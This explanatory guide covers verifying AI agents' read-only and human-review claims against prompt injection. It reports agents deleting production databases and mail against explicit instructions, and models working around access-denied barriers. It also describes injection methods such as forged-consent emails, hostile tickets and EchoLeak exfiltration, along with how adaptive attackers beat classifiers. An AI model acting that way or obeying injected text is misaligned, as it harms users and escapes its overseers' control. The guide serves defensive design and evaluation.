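# How to verify that an AI agent's declared limits hold under attack

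## What is claimed when an agent is called read-only or human-reviewed?

An AI agent is a language model together with the software, tools and credentials that let it act on other computer systems. A chatbot produces text for a person to read, but an agent can also look up a customer's record, change a calendar or send an email. The access it needs for this work also lets it do damage. Vendors therefore declare limits on the agents they sell, such as that an agent is "read-only" or "sends nothing without human review". Both phrases have several meanings in current use, so a buyer who wants to check such a limit first has to establish what the vendor is claiming.

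*Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards agency NIST, describes an agent system as at least one generative model and "scaffolding software" that equips the model with tools. The scaffold is ordinary code that builds the model's input, runs the tools and returns the results.

A hypothetical AI support agent for an online shop reads customers' support tickets, looks up their orders in the customer database and drafts replies. Its vendor promises that the agent is read-only on the database and that it cannot send email without review.

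Suppose an employee types "answer ticket 4471". The scaffold assembles an input from the vendor's standing instructions, the employee's request and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the arguments it takes. The model outputs a tool call, a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. Here it requests the ticket reader with the number 4471. The call has no effect until the scaffold runs the function. As Anthropic's *How tool use works* puts it, "The model never runs anything on its own." The scaffold then adds the ticket's text to the next input. The customer wants to know where a parcel is, so the model next outputs a call to the database tool.

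To run that call, the scaffold connects to the database with a credential (a password, key or token) that identifies the caller and determines what the caller may do. The database returns the order, and the model's third output is a call to the email tool, with an address and the text of a reply. If the vendor's second promise holds, the scaffold stops here and shows the draft to a person. Once that person approves, the scaffold sends the message to the mail server using another credential, and the customer receives it. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same loop in five steps, and there too the code is executed by the application, not the model.

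Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets agents discover and call tools on separate servers. A database company can publish one MCP server that any agent supporting the standard can use.

The model produces text, and the effects depend on what the other parts of the agent do with it. Cuneo, Chun and Khanna (2026), in *AI-GRACE*, a proposed method for deciding how to deploy agents, point out that the same language model can support a read-only assistant or an agent with authority to change operational records. Evaluating the model alone cannot justify either deployment.

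### The operating envelope

A vendor's limits, stated in full, define an operating envelope, which is the effects the agent can have and the conditions attached to them. Cuneo and colleagues include permitted actions, prohibited actions and required approvals, within a stated scope of accounts, data, tools and counterparties. They also include resource limits, a duration and conditions for revoking the agent's authority. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) gives a more formal version with five components: the actions the agent may perform, the subject areas it may reason about, safety properties that must hold in every run, regulatory constraints, and a level of autonomy.

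What should happen at the edge of the envelope? *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) defines the permitted actions as

$$D = \{a \in A : \sigma(a) \wedge \epsilon(a) \wedge \pi(a) \wedge \iota(a)\}$$

where $A$ contains every action available and the four conditions are semantic, evidentiary, procedural and institutional. Roughly, the action must fit the meaning of the task, rest on enough evidence, follow the procedure and have the organisation's authority behind it. Inside $D$ the agent may act. At the boundary it must ask, and outside it must escalate or abstain. Software often has to infer whether the conditions hold from natural language or a model's judgment, and for those cases the paper substitutes a probability: the action goes ahead if the conditions hold with probability at least $\alpha(R(a))$, a threshold that never falls as the severity $R(a)$ rises. An envelope of this second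 kind lets some wrong actions through by design.

A complete envelope for the support agent might let it read the ticket and the orders of the customer who wrote it, and send that customer one email if a person has approved the text. The vendor's two phrases leave open whether the agent may read other customers' records, close a ticket, or issue a refund through a payment tool, so a buyer can easily assume limits the vendor never promised.

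### What "read-only" can refer to

In the loosest sense, the phrase describes only the model's instructions. A vendor may call an agent "read-only" because its prompt tells it not to change the database, even though the database tool accepts any query and the credential allows writes.

A vendor may instead use "read-only" to describe the tools an agent is given. In a guide to its MCP server, GitHub describes a read-only variant for pull requests (proposed code changes) that provides only tools for listing and reading them. The VS Code editor then skips its permission prompts because these tools make no changes, so the read-only label also removes a human check. Yet GitHub lists leaving comments among the uses of this setup. A comment doesn't change the code, but it is a lasting change to the project's records, whoever posts it.

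It also matters whether a tool is withheld by the client, the program on the user's side, or by the server. The simplest method in MotherDuck's *Restricting to read-only access* is to block the read-write query tool in the client. The server still exposes the tool, so the restriction lasts only as long as the client's configuration stays in place. The same page also describes a special access token that applies the restriction on the server.

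In a stronger sense, "read-only" means that the agent connects as a database user without write permission, so the database rejects any change, whichever tool sends the request. Couchbase's *Read-Only Mode* describes the company's own switch as an added layer and database permissions as "the authoritative boundary". MongoDB likewise advises customers both to turn on its server's read-only option, which limits the tools that can run, and to connect as a read-only database user.

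The database companies Couchbase, MongoDB and Supabase can all truthfully advertise a read-only mode, but their defaults differ. Couchbase turns it on by default. MongoDB leaves it off, so writes go through until somebody changes the setting. Supabase recommends it but leaves the choice to the user.

In the strictest sense, a read-only agent makes no "persistent changes outside of the AI agent system itself", which NIST calls "external state". The support agent cannot qualify because it sends email.

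Supabase's descriptions of its read-only flag show how much the last two senses can differ. Archestra's catalogue page *Connect Supabase to your AI assistants* preserves an older description, in which the flag ran database queries as a read-only user but did not apply to tools that create projects or branches. An agent in that mode could not write to any table but could still create a new project. According to Supabase's current documentation, the mode is still called read-only but now disables those tools too, along with others that pause projects, delete branches or deploy code.

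A ban on writing also does not limit what an agent may disclose. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) lists unauthorised extraction of data, along with modification and destruction, among the goals of an attacker targeting an agent that answers questions from databases. The support agent could change nothing in the database and still include one customer's address in a reply to another.

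### What "human review" can cover

OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists four settings for connected apps. Under "Always ask", ChatGPT asks before it reads information or makes changes. Under "Allow read actions", it asks only before making changes. "Allow low-risk actions" approves low-risk actions automatically, while higher-risk ones "may require confirmation or be denied". "Allow all actions" removes the additional prompts. A vendor could describe an agent under any of the first three settings as human-reviewed. OpenAI gives sending an email as an example of an action that can need additional review, so the support agent's replies would probably pause under the third setting, though the wording doesn't guarantee it.

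Cuneo and colleagues' scale separates these cases. At level 2, "Act with Approval", each consequential external action needs explicit human approval. At level 3, the agent carries out a defined class of such actions without individual approval. "Sends nothing without human review" sounds like level 2, but the agent is at level 3 for any emails that count as low-risk and go out automatically.

Whether a person reviews an agent's actions by default can depend on implementation details that a buyer never sees. Anthropic's *Permission policies* explains that on the company's platform for hosted agents, built-in tools run without approval by default, while tools from MCP servers wait for approval by default. The policies do not cover custom tools, which run in the developer's own application. If the support agent's vendor builds on this platform, an email tool on an MCP server pauses for a person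 unless the vendor changes the setting. The same function built as a custom tool pauses only if the vendor's own code makes it pause. The vendor's product page could be identical in both cases.

The platform also has an "auto" policy, under which the server evaluates each call, based partly on what the user has asked for, and then runs it, denies it or pauses it for approval. Anthropic warns that if a developer relays untrusted text in the user's messages, the server treats that text as the user's intent and may allow a call because of it. If a support agent forwarded tickets this way, whoever wrote a ticket could influence whether anyone reviews the reply.

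Glean's *Run without user confirmation* says that new tools in its agent builder start with confirmation on, but one setting lets them create tickets or update records "without human review". A Microsoft (2026) roadmap entry for Copilot Studio describes an approval switch for each tool in each agent, which works independently of the agent's instructions. The reviewer can deny a call, approve it, or approve it for the session, which presumably lets later calls run without new approval. A review step that covers every message may still be weak because people click through prompts, a problem that the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* calls "the illusion of oversight".

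### Prompt injection and the threat model

These ambiguities matter more because of prompt injection, in which somebody plants text in material the agent reads and the model treats that text as an instruction. The support agent is exposed to this attack because its model receives the vendor's instructions, the employee's request and the customer's ticket in a single input, and it cannot reliably treat the ticket as only material to read.

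The Frontier Model Forum calls the attack direct when the user types the malicious text into the system, and indirect when the text is in an outside source such as a webpage, a document or a tool's output. In its example, a stranger sends an email with hidden instructions, and the recipient's email agent follows them, collecting sensitive messages from the inbox and sending them to the attacker. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues use one term for both kinds, which can be hard to tell apart in the case of the support agent. A customer who writes into a chat window is a user, but the same customer's words are third-party data when they are in a ticket that an employee later asks the agent to answer.

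The gap between what the author of the text may do and what the agent may do is a better guide to the danger. As Beurer-Kellner and colleagues observe, the owner of a personal email assistant has nothing to gain by attacking it, because the assistant has only the owner's access. A ticket's author, however, is entitled to see only one customer's orders, while the support agent can read everyone's.

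The threat model for checking the vendor's two claims therefore starts with an attacker who controls some of the content the agent reads, such as a ticket, an attachment, or a name that a customer typed into an account form years ago and that is still stored in the database. The attacker doesn't need a password or access to the shop's servers.

The threat model should also include the vendor, which may be careless. Glama's copy of *Read-Only Mode Fix* (2026), a developers' note about the database company Neon's MCP server, records that the code always set the read-only flag to false. Users whose tokens granted only read access could still reach tools that create projects and delete branches. A vendor may also depend on tools that somebody else can change. In its directory entry for Supabase's connector, Anthropic tells users that it cannot verify that developers' tools will work as intended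 "or that they won't change". Or a vendor may misstate its product, out of optimism or on purpose. A buyer who allows for these possibilities cannot treat the product description as evidence that its claims are true.

### "Does not" and "cannot"

Suppose the support agent's vendor reports that the agent never changed a database row in a trial of 50,000 tickets. This is evidence that the agent *does not* write to the database, but the buyer may have understood that it *cannot*.

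"Does not" and "cannot" differ in which model outputs they cover. Let $m$ be an output of the model, $S(m)$ the effects that the rest of the system produces from it, and $E$ the operating envelope. "Does not" means that $S(m)$ stayed within $E$ for every output in the trial, while "cannot" means that it stays within $E$ for every output the model could produce. An attacker who writes tickets looks for outputs that the trial never produced, so only the "cannot" claim still applies once the model follows the attacker's text. That claim also covers ordinary mistakes and an uncompromised model that pursues the wrong objective, which NIST lists as a separate risk.

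Even the claim that an agent does not do something needs better evidence than the agent's word. The model gets the outcome of a tool call only through the text the scaffold returns, and OpenAI lets the developer choose the format of that text. Cuneo and colleagues therefore separate an agent's account of an action from the authoritative execution record. For the support agent, that record would be the database's log of changes.

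Beurer-Kellner and colleagues ask for the stronger statement, arguing that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, its design must make it "impossible" for that text to trigger a consequential action. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) offers a proof of this kind for agents that do security work. The contract limits effects such as connecting to a network, operating on files and running programs, and a monitor outside the model denies any effect that would break those limits. If every effect passes through the monitor, and the monitor can observe it, the agent keeps to the contract whatever the model does.

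That theorem excludes effects that bypass the monitor, mistakes in the written policy, and information that leaks through covert channels such as timing. A claim that an agent "cannot" do something always depends on a list of effects and a correct configuration, and a vendor who makes that claim should be able to produce both.

The vendor can say that the support agent "cannot" change the database if the agent's only database credential belongs to a user without write permission. Even a model wholly under an attacker's control could not then alter a row through that connection. A second credential with wider rights, left somewhere in the scaffold, would make the claim false. The email promise supports a narrower "cannot", which is that no message leaves before a person approves it, however good or bad that person's judgment is. If the vendor has put either limit only in the prompt, nothing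 outside the model enforces it, and the claim is only as reliable as the model's resistance to a hostile ticket.

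## How far can the model itself be relied on to keep to a limit?

A vendor who has written a limit into the prompt can strengthen it by choosing a model trained to rank the vendor's instructions above other text, and by running a classifier that looks for injected instructions. Both measures make a forbidden action less likely, but neither makes it impossible.

### Instructions in the prompt

The vendor's standing instructions, or system prompt, are text at the start of the model's input. The model uses the whole input to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), picks one, and repeats. The instruction "Never change the database" lowers the probability of the tokens that would make up a write request, but the model can still pick them, and no other program enforces the instruction. The instruction also may not last the whole session. Lambert (2026), in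 *Ensuring proper AI security controls*, a developer's account of building a personal assistant, points out that a model's input has a limited size and that software may compact earlier text to make room.

Agents have broken plain instructions with no attacker involved. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that a coding agent from Replit had deleted his live database, although he had told it to make no changes without his permission. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones, which is a limit enforced outside the model.

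In April 2026 a company founder said that an agent in the Cursor code editor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus, had deleted his company's production database and all its backups with a single call to a cloud provider. In its headline, Live Science reported that the deletion took nine seconds and quoted the agent's statement that it had "violated every principle" it was given. A model's ability to restate its instructions afterwards is little assurance that it will follow them. Lambert cites this case and that of Summer Yue, who works on AI at Meta. Her agent began deleting her email in bulk even after she had explicitly told it to stop.

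These are users' accounts of single events, so they give no rate. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September, gives rates from a test in which models working in simulated offices ran into a barrier such as an access-denied error. GPT-5.6 Sol, the earlier model, looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 19%. Most of these situations were low-stakes, and OpenAI had switched off safeguards outside the model that might have stopped the workarounds. When the refusal came from a second model reviewing its commands, Astra never tried to get around it.

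Another of OpenAI's tests is directly relevant to the limit "sends nothing without human review". OpenAI gives its deployed agents a confirmation policy, which consists of written instructions on when to pause for the user's approval, for example before sending certain messages. The test tasks were deliberately confusing, but each could be completed safely. Adding the policy cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorised external communication from 12.9% to 8.4%, and Astra's from 1.7% to 1.4%. Moving from Sol to Astra therefore lowered the rate far more than adding the policy did. Because the rate was still above zero with both, a vendor who relied on them could not truthfully say that the agent sends nothing without review.

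Stating a limit clearly helps a model keep to it. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) describes 100 scenarios in which a colleague's email asked an agent for two things: an internal task that it was allowed to do, and a message to an outsider that its user had not approved. When the user had described only the permitted work, Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent the outside message in 6 of the 100 scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34 and GPT-5.2 in 65. When the user also said that external communication needed sign-off, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 never sent it, and GPT-5.2 still did in 12%. A vendor should therefore write the limit down, although these scenarios did not test whether it would hold under attack.

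Security practitioners tend to be blunter. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* reports guidance by Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon Web Services and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute. They write that prompts can be "bypassed, ignored, or overridden" and that "the model is never the control".

### Training a model to rank instructions

Developers train a model to apply an order of priority, known as an instruction hierarchy, to help it tell instructions from material it should only read. Instructions from the system and the developer outrank the user's, and instructions in a tool's output should not redirect the agent at all.

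OpenAI uses an automated attacker called GPT-Red to train models to keep to their limits. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), the company rewarded GPT-Red for finding prompts that made other models violate higher-priority instructions, then used those prompts to improve the models' defences. The models learn from examples which instructions take priority. This training produces no rule that anyone could inspect and prove, so experiments are needed to find out how well a model resists attacks unlike those examples.

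In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.99% of direct attacks. It resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks on average, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Hostile tickets are indirect attacks, so about one in 500 would succeed at that rate.

A model can also learn to resist injections without learning to respect its user's limits. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian compared Meta's Llama 3.3 with SecAlign, a version of it further trained to resist prompt injection. They gave both models 4,300 emails containing injections that people had written for a public challenge, and neither model sent the email the attacker wanted. They then tested the models on ordinary business emails, with a user who had asked only for reading tasks, such as a summary. The system prompt allowed sending email when appropriate, but these tasks required no replies. Llama replied to about half of the emails, and SecAlign to more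 than 85%.

The paper suggests that SecAlign's training suppressed responses to familiar injection patterns, or assumed a simpler setting in which the model should never act on outside content. The result comes from one modified model of an older generation, so it is weak evidence about GPT-6 Astra. But it does mean that a vendor's injection score does not measure whether the agent stays within what its user asked for.

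### Classifiers that look for injected instructions

A classifier is a separate model that scores a piece of text or a proposed tool call. The scaffold blocks anything that scores above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more legitimate work. Unless every attack scores higher than all legitimate work, any threshold will miss some attacks or block some legitimate work.

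Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two such layers. "Probes" inspect tool results before the model acts on them and flag anything that looks like an injected instruction. Auto mode, now the default setting in the company's coding agent, adds a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous tool calls. An attacker has to get past both layers. The classifier can stop an action regardless of the model's decision, but it still relies on judging whether a call looks dangerous.

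Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian found a kind of attack that input classifiers barely detect. They wrote 8,400 business emails in pairs that differed by a single clause. One email in each pair claimed that the recipient's AI assistant already had authority to reply, and the other did not. Two versions of Meta's Prompt Guard classifier had AUROCs of 0.43 and 0.59 on these emails. AUROC is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen attack above a randomly chosen harmless text. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

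Prompt Guard was at a disadvantage in this test because it looks for wording typical of injections, and these emails contained none. It also saw only the email, when the right answer depended on what the user had authorised. But the shop's classifier would have the same two problems with a ticket that reads "your manager has already agreed to this refund".

### Attackers who adapt

Developers have often tested their defences on a fixed list of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues (2025) tuned their attacks to each of twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, which is closer to what a determined attacker would do. They used gradient descent, reinforcement learning, random search and human effort. The defences' developers had originally reported attack success rates near zero for most of the twelve, but the tuned attacks succeeded more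 than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

Those defences are old, but a test from September 2026 shows the same effect in a current model. Anthropic used Shade, an automated attacker made by the security firm Gray Swan, on 40 coding scenarios with 200 attempts at each. With the probes off, 2.68% of attempts against Claude Opus 5 succeeded. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version of Shade, for longer and on more varied attacks, and ran it on the same scenarios. It succeeded in 90.93% of attempts with the probes off and 18.21% with them on. In both cases, at least one attempt succeeded in every scenario.

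A buyer who had seen only the first result would have thought Opus 5 was fairly safe. Anthropic regards the stronger attacker as a stress test and calls its threat model "highly permissive", because Gray Swan trained the attacker on the same scenarios used in the test. Real attackers usually don't know how their target is set up, and repeated attempts raise the chance of detection. That argument is reasonable for an agent inside one company, but less reassuring for a support agent that a vendor sells to thousands of shops, because an attacker could become a customer and study the product at leisure.

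### Attack rates in September 2026

The table gives the main results from the September system cards for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a successor to Fable 5.1 on 9 November, so the Fable figures are one version old. For the Gray Swan benchmark, the percentage is the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds. In the other rows, it is the share of all attempts that succeeded, followed by the number of scenarios with at least one success.

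| Model | Type of attack | Attempts per scenario | Injection safeguards off | Injection safeguards on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan benchmark, 1,810 selected attacks | 15 | not reported | 8.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Gray Swan benchmark, 1,804 selected attacks | 15 | 1.0% | not reported |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Shade, coding | 200 | 9.26% (31 of 40) | 2.05% (18 of 40) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Stronger Shade, coding | 200 | 56.87% (38 of 40) | 12.80% (36 of 40) |
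| Claude Fable 5.1 | Shade, operating a computer through its screen | 200 | 0.07% (2 of 14) | 0.07% (2 of 14) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Browser attacks developed against an older model | 10 | 2.64% (10 of 110) | 0% (0 of 110) |

Gray Swan's benchmark grew out of public competitions, which Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports one in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, and at least one attack succeeded against every model. The benchmark reuses a fixed list of attacks that worked across several models, so the score depends on which attacks are on the list. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gave Claude Opus 5's result after 15 attempts as 2.0%. In September, Anthropic put it at 4.8%, with nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks in the reported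 set.

The type of task matters as much as the model. According to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment in February 2026. Through a graphical interface, the chance of a breach reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Which setting is weakest can also depend on the test. Shade broke Fable 5.1 far more often in coding than through a graphical interface, but Anthropic reports the reverse on Gray Swan's benchmark, where the chance of a breach after 15 attempts was 4.1% through a graphical interface and 0.3% in coding. The support agent works through tool calls, so it is closest to the benchmark's tool-use scenarios, where the chance of a breach was 0.0%.

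Most of the responses behind the Fable 5.1 coding figures came from a different model. Anthropic runs other classifiers to catch misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and when one of these blocks a request, an older model answers instead. In the first Shade coding test, Claude Opus 4.8 produced 95% of the valid responses. With the stronger attacker, it handled about 64% of requests, and all the successful attacks were against it. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered led to a breach. This may be partly because Gray Swan had trained the attacker on earlier Claude models. If a vendor says that its agent "runs on Fable 5.1", the buyer therefore still does not know which model will read a given ticket.

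Still, models have improved a great deal. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported that ten attempts with very strong attacks had a 33.6% chance of breaching the model on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark. On the current benchmark, Fable 5.1's figure for ten attempts is 0.7%. The comparison is rough because the attacks differ, but the improvement is clear enough to ask whether a future model could resist every attack.

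### The argument that no model can

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that an agent acting on its own will always face a trade-off between obeying some attacks and refusing some honest requests. Their example is an email that asks for a travel refund and says that the head of department has approved it. The argument has four premises:

1. Whether an action is appropriate depends on facts about the world, such as who is asking and with what authority. The refund is right if the head of department approved it and wrong otherwise.
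2. The agent can check some of these facts. For others it has only somebody's word.
3. An attacker can make the same uncheckable claim when it is false. The honest case and the attack then look identical to the agent.
4. The agent's decision can depend only on what it observes, so it acts with the same probability in both cases.

Call the shared observation $o$, the action $a$, and the probability that the agent acts $\pi(o,a)$. Then

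$$\underbrace{\pi(o,a)}_{\text{carries out the attack}} + \underbrace{1-\pi(o,a)}_{\text{refuses the honest request}} = 1$$

so at least one of the two errors has a probability of one half or more. A more capable model does no better, because the information it would need is missing from what it observes.

The mathematics is hard to dispute, but the conclusion depends mostly on the third premise. The authors acknowledge that the theorem does not prove that every deployment contains a pair of cases that look the same to the agent. The agent can tell the two cases apart if it can check a cryptographic signature, look up an approval in a trusted record or ask the user. The authors' forecast that uncheckable claims will become more common as agents gain autonomy is plausible but not yet established.

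In the paper's test of how often current models fall for such claims, one model wrote emails to another that served as an email assistant. The user had not authorised the assistant to send anything. The attacker could revise its emails over up to 15 rounds of feedback in each of three separate runs. It succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the unrevised emails, mostly by forging evidence that the user had already consented. The target was Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the best emails also worked on GPT-5.4 63.3% of the time without further changes. However, the attacker knew the assistant's system prompt, which told the assistant to act without asking the user and so ruled out one of the checks that would have broken the third premise.

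The argument applies differently to the shop's two limits. Under a strict read-only promise, no ticket can make a database write appropriate, so the vendor can block every write without mistakenly refusing an honest request. The email promise, however, allows a message to go out if a person has approved it. A model that has to infer approval from the text it reads faces the dilemma in the theorem. It can avoid that dilemma only if the approval reaches the system by a route that a ticket's author cannot imitate.

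Even if the argument is right, lower attack rates are useful when the possible damage is small. If a shop receives $N$ hostile tickets a year, each succeeds with probability $p$, and a success costs at most $L$, the expected loss is at most $NpL$. At OpenAI's average rates for indirect attacks, 1,000 hostile tickets would lead to about 38 successes with GPT-5.6 Sol and two with GPT-6 Astra. If the worst outcome is a wrongful refund of $50, the maximum expected loss falls from about $1,900 to about $100, a loss many shops would accept. This calculation is only an illustration because, as TechRepublic notes, such percentages measure attempts in OpenAI's test environments and do not give the probability of a real breach.

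OpenAI uses a low-stakes agent of this kind to run a vending machine in one of its offices. GPT-Red got it to offer an item worth more than $100 for 50 cents and to cancel another customer's order. That is embarrassing, but the damage is limited to the contents of the machine. If one success against the support agent could expose every customer's address, two successes a year would be nearly as bad as 38. The agent's permissions keep $L$ small, but a vendor who sets them in the prompt ("refund no more than $50") makes the cap on damage depend on the model's obedience, just like the limit it is supposed to back up.

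## What can be enforced outside the model?

Suppose the support agent can issue refunds, and its vendor moves the $50 cap from the prompt into the refund tool's code. If a hijacked model then requests a $5,000 refund, the tool will reject it. The cap now holds only if that code is correct, it runs on every refund, and the agent can't switch it off. Computer scientists worked out these conditions in the 1970s for computers that many people shared.

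### The reference monitor

In 1972 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and it had to assume that some of them would write hostile programs. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) recommended building such systems around a reference monitor, which checks every attempt to use data, a program or a device against a list of what the user behind it may do. Anderson required the monitor to be tamper-proof, to run on every access, and to be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. If it were too large for that, nobody could know that it works in every case.

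Commercial systems of the day failed this standard. On one Honeywell machine, the hardware confined each user's program to its own memory, but it suspended this check when most parts of the operating system ran on the program's behalf. Treating the whole operating system as the monitor did not help, because at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was too large to test completely.

A language model is also far too large, so the monitor has to be ordinary code outside it. That code can still fail the other two requirements. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026), a mathematical study of agents under attack, describes a 2025 vulnerability in GitHub Copilot. The agent had to ask before running a terminal command, but it could write files in the user's project without asking. One of those files held a setting that turned off the confirmations, so an injected instruction could make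 the agent change the setting and then run a command without asking. The VS Code editor now makes the agent ask before it edits that file.

Anderson's demand that the monitor run on every access is close to what Saltzer and Schroeder call complete mediation in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Levchenko's computer security course, *CSE 127* (2017), reprints the page where they explain it. Saltzer and Schroeder are wary of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because permissions change. A support agent takes that kind of shortcut when it keeps one customer's access token after moving on to the next ticket.

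Two more principles from the same page apply directly to agents. Least privilege means each program runs with only the permissions its job needs, which limits the damage from an error or an attack. Fail-safe defaults mean the system refuses any action that no rule allows. A mistake in such a system usually blocks something legitimate, and somebody complains. If the system allows any action that no rule forbids, a mistake lets something through and may go unnoticed.

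Anderson thought a secure query system was feasible even on the machines of the time, if users could run queries but not write programs. Likewise, a support agent with a ticket reader, an order lookup and an email tool can do only what those functions do. If the vendor adds a tool that runs code, the monitor has to cover everything a program could do. The main risk Anderson saw in the query system was a trap door that somebody had built into the software, and the shop has to trust the vendor not to have built one.

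### The confused deputy

A monitor can check every access and still allow one it should block. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. Users of its compiler, a program that translates source code, could name a file to receive debugging output. According to University of Texas lecture slides, also called *The Confused Deputy*, the compiler had permission to write to the system's billing file because it recorded each user's computing time there. A user who named the billing file for debugging output could make the compiler overwrite it. The operating system's check passed because the compiler was allowed to write to that file. The compiler had one authority from the system and another from the user, and the check did not distinguish between them.

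The support agent is in the same position. It has authority from the shop and much less from the ticket's author. If the author persuades it to look up someone else's order, the database returns the order because the agent's credential is valid.

Hardy suggests a remedy in his subtitle, "why capabilities might have been invented". Saltzer and Schroeder define a capability as an unforgeable ticket which proves that its holder may use a particular object. In the shop, the ticketing system could issue a token that covers only the orders of the customer who wrote ticket 4471, and the order tool could refuse any lookup without it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues similarly suggest that a customer service chatbot should have no access to other users' data during a session. They also advise that an agent's access should never exceed its user's. That rule is too weak for the shop, where the user is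 an employee who may read every order, so the agent's access should be limited to what the ticket's author may see.

### Six places to refuse an action

An enforcement point is where software refuses a forbidden action. An agent can have six kinds outside the model, and a vendor can use several at once.

The simplest measure is to leave a tool out. If the scaffold has no refund function, no model output can produce a refund unless another tool has the same effect. Such overlaps are easy to miss. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that a standard command for finding files can also execute code on the files it finds, and they recommend giving the agent a tool that only searches.

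For tools that the agent does need, the scaffold can check the name and arguments of each call against a set of rules. The tool's server can run the same check, which protects the data from every client, not only this vendor's scaffold. Both checks depend on code that the buyer usually did not write. Neon's read-only flag, for example, was a server check that never took effect.

Database permissions are often easier to rely on, because the shop can create the agent's database user itself. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues see less need to isolate database queries than general program code, since the query language SQL can do less and databases come with access controls. But permissions cannot take into account why a query is sent, and the agent may send exactly the same query for an honest customer and for an attacker.

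An agent that runs code also needs a sandbox, a restricted environment in which the operating system limits the files, programs and connections the code can use. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes Python code to analyse query results. They judge that a sandbox would not make this agent less useful, but the code could still leak data through the charts and answers it is supposed to produce.

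Finally, a firewall or proxy can limit which outside addresses the agent's machine may connect to (network egress). Dongol describes how such a limit failed in EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot. An email made Copilot put the user's data into the web address of an image. The user's software fetched the image through a Microsoft Teams address on the allowed list, and that address forwarded the request to the attacker.

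The table applies all six to the support agent, here without a refund tool.

| Enforcement point | Setting for the support agent | What it stops | What it trusts | What the buyer can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools left out | Only a ticket reader, an order lookup and an email tool | Refunds, changes to tickets, free-form queries | That the three tools do nothing beyond their descriptions | The list of tools the scaffold offers the model |
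| Scaffold rules | Lookups and emails only for the ticket's author | Lookups of other customers, mail to strangers | The scaffold's code and its record of who wrote the ticket | The rules and the log of refused calls |
| Tool server | The order server demands a token for one customer | Lookups of other customers, even if the scaffold is faulty | The server's code and whoever runs it | The server's version and settings, and its answer to a forbidden request |
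| Database role | Permission to read the orders table and nothing else | Every write, and reads of other tables | The database, and the absence of a second credential | The role's permissions as the database lists them, and a list of the agent's credentials |
| Operating-system sandbox | No access to other programs or to files that hold credentials | Use of a password or key left on the machine | The operating system and the sandbox's configuration | The configuration, and the account under which the agent runs |
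| Network egress | Connections only to the model provider, ticketing system, order server and mail server | Direct transfer of data to an attacker's machine | Every address on the list | The firewall's rules and its log of connections |

The best place to enforce a limit is usually as close as possible to what it protects, because that leaves fewer ways around it. The database role can enforce the read-only promise by itself, and the shop can confirm this without seeing the vendor's code. The email promise is harder to enforce because a mail server cannot distinguish an approved message from an unapproved one. The vendor could keep the mail credential out of the scaffold and give it only to a small program that sends a message once a person has approved it.

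### Isolating the model from untrusted text

Permissions cannot rule out an action that the agent sometimes has to take, such as sending email. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner et al.) therefore describes six agent designs in which untrusted text has little influence over the agent's actions.

In the action-selector pattern, the model only chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results. A support agent built this way could send a tracking link or a page about returns, and no text in the order records could affect it. It could not handle a complaint that fits none of the listed actions.

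The plan-then-execute pattern returns tool results to the model, but only after the model has fixed its sequence of tool calls. For example, an assistant asked to email today's schedule to the user's boss plans to read the calendar and then email the boss. A hostile calendar entry cannot add a third step or change the recipient, but it can change what the email says. The support agent does not fit this pattern well, because the request is in the ticket itself. Given only "answer ticket 4471", the agent has to plan before reading the ticket, so it can plan only something general, such as looking up the customer's orders and replying.

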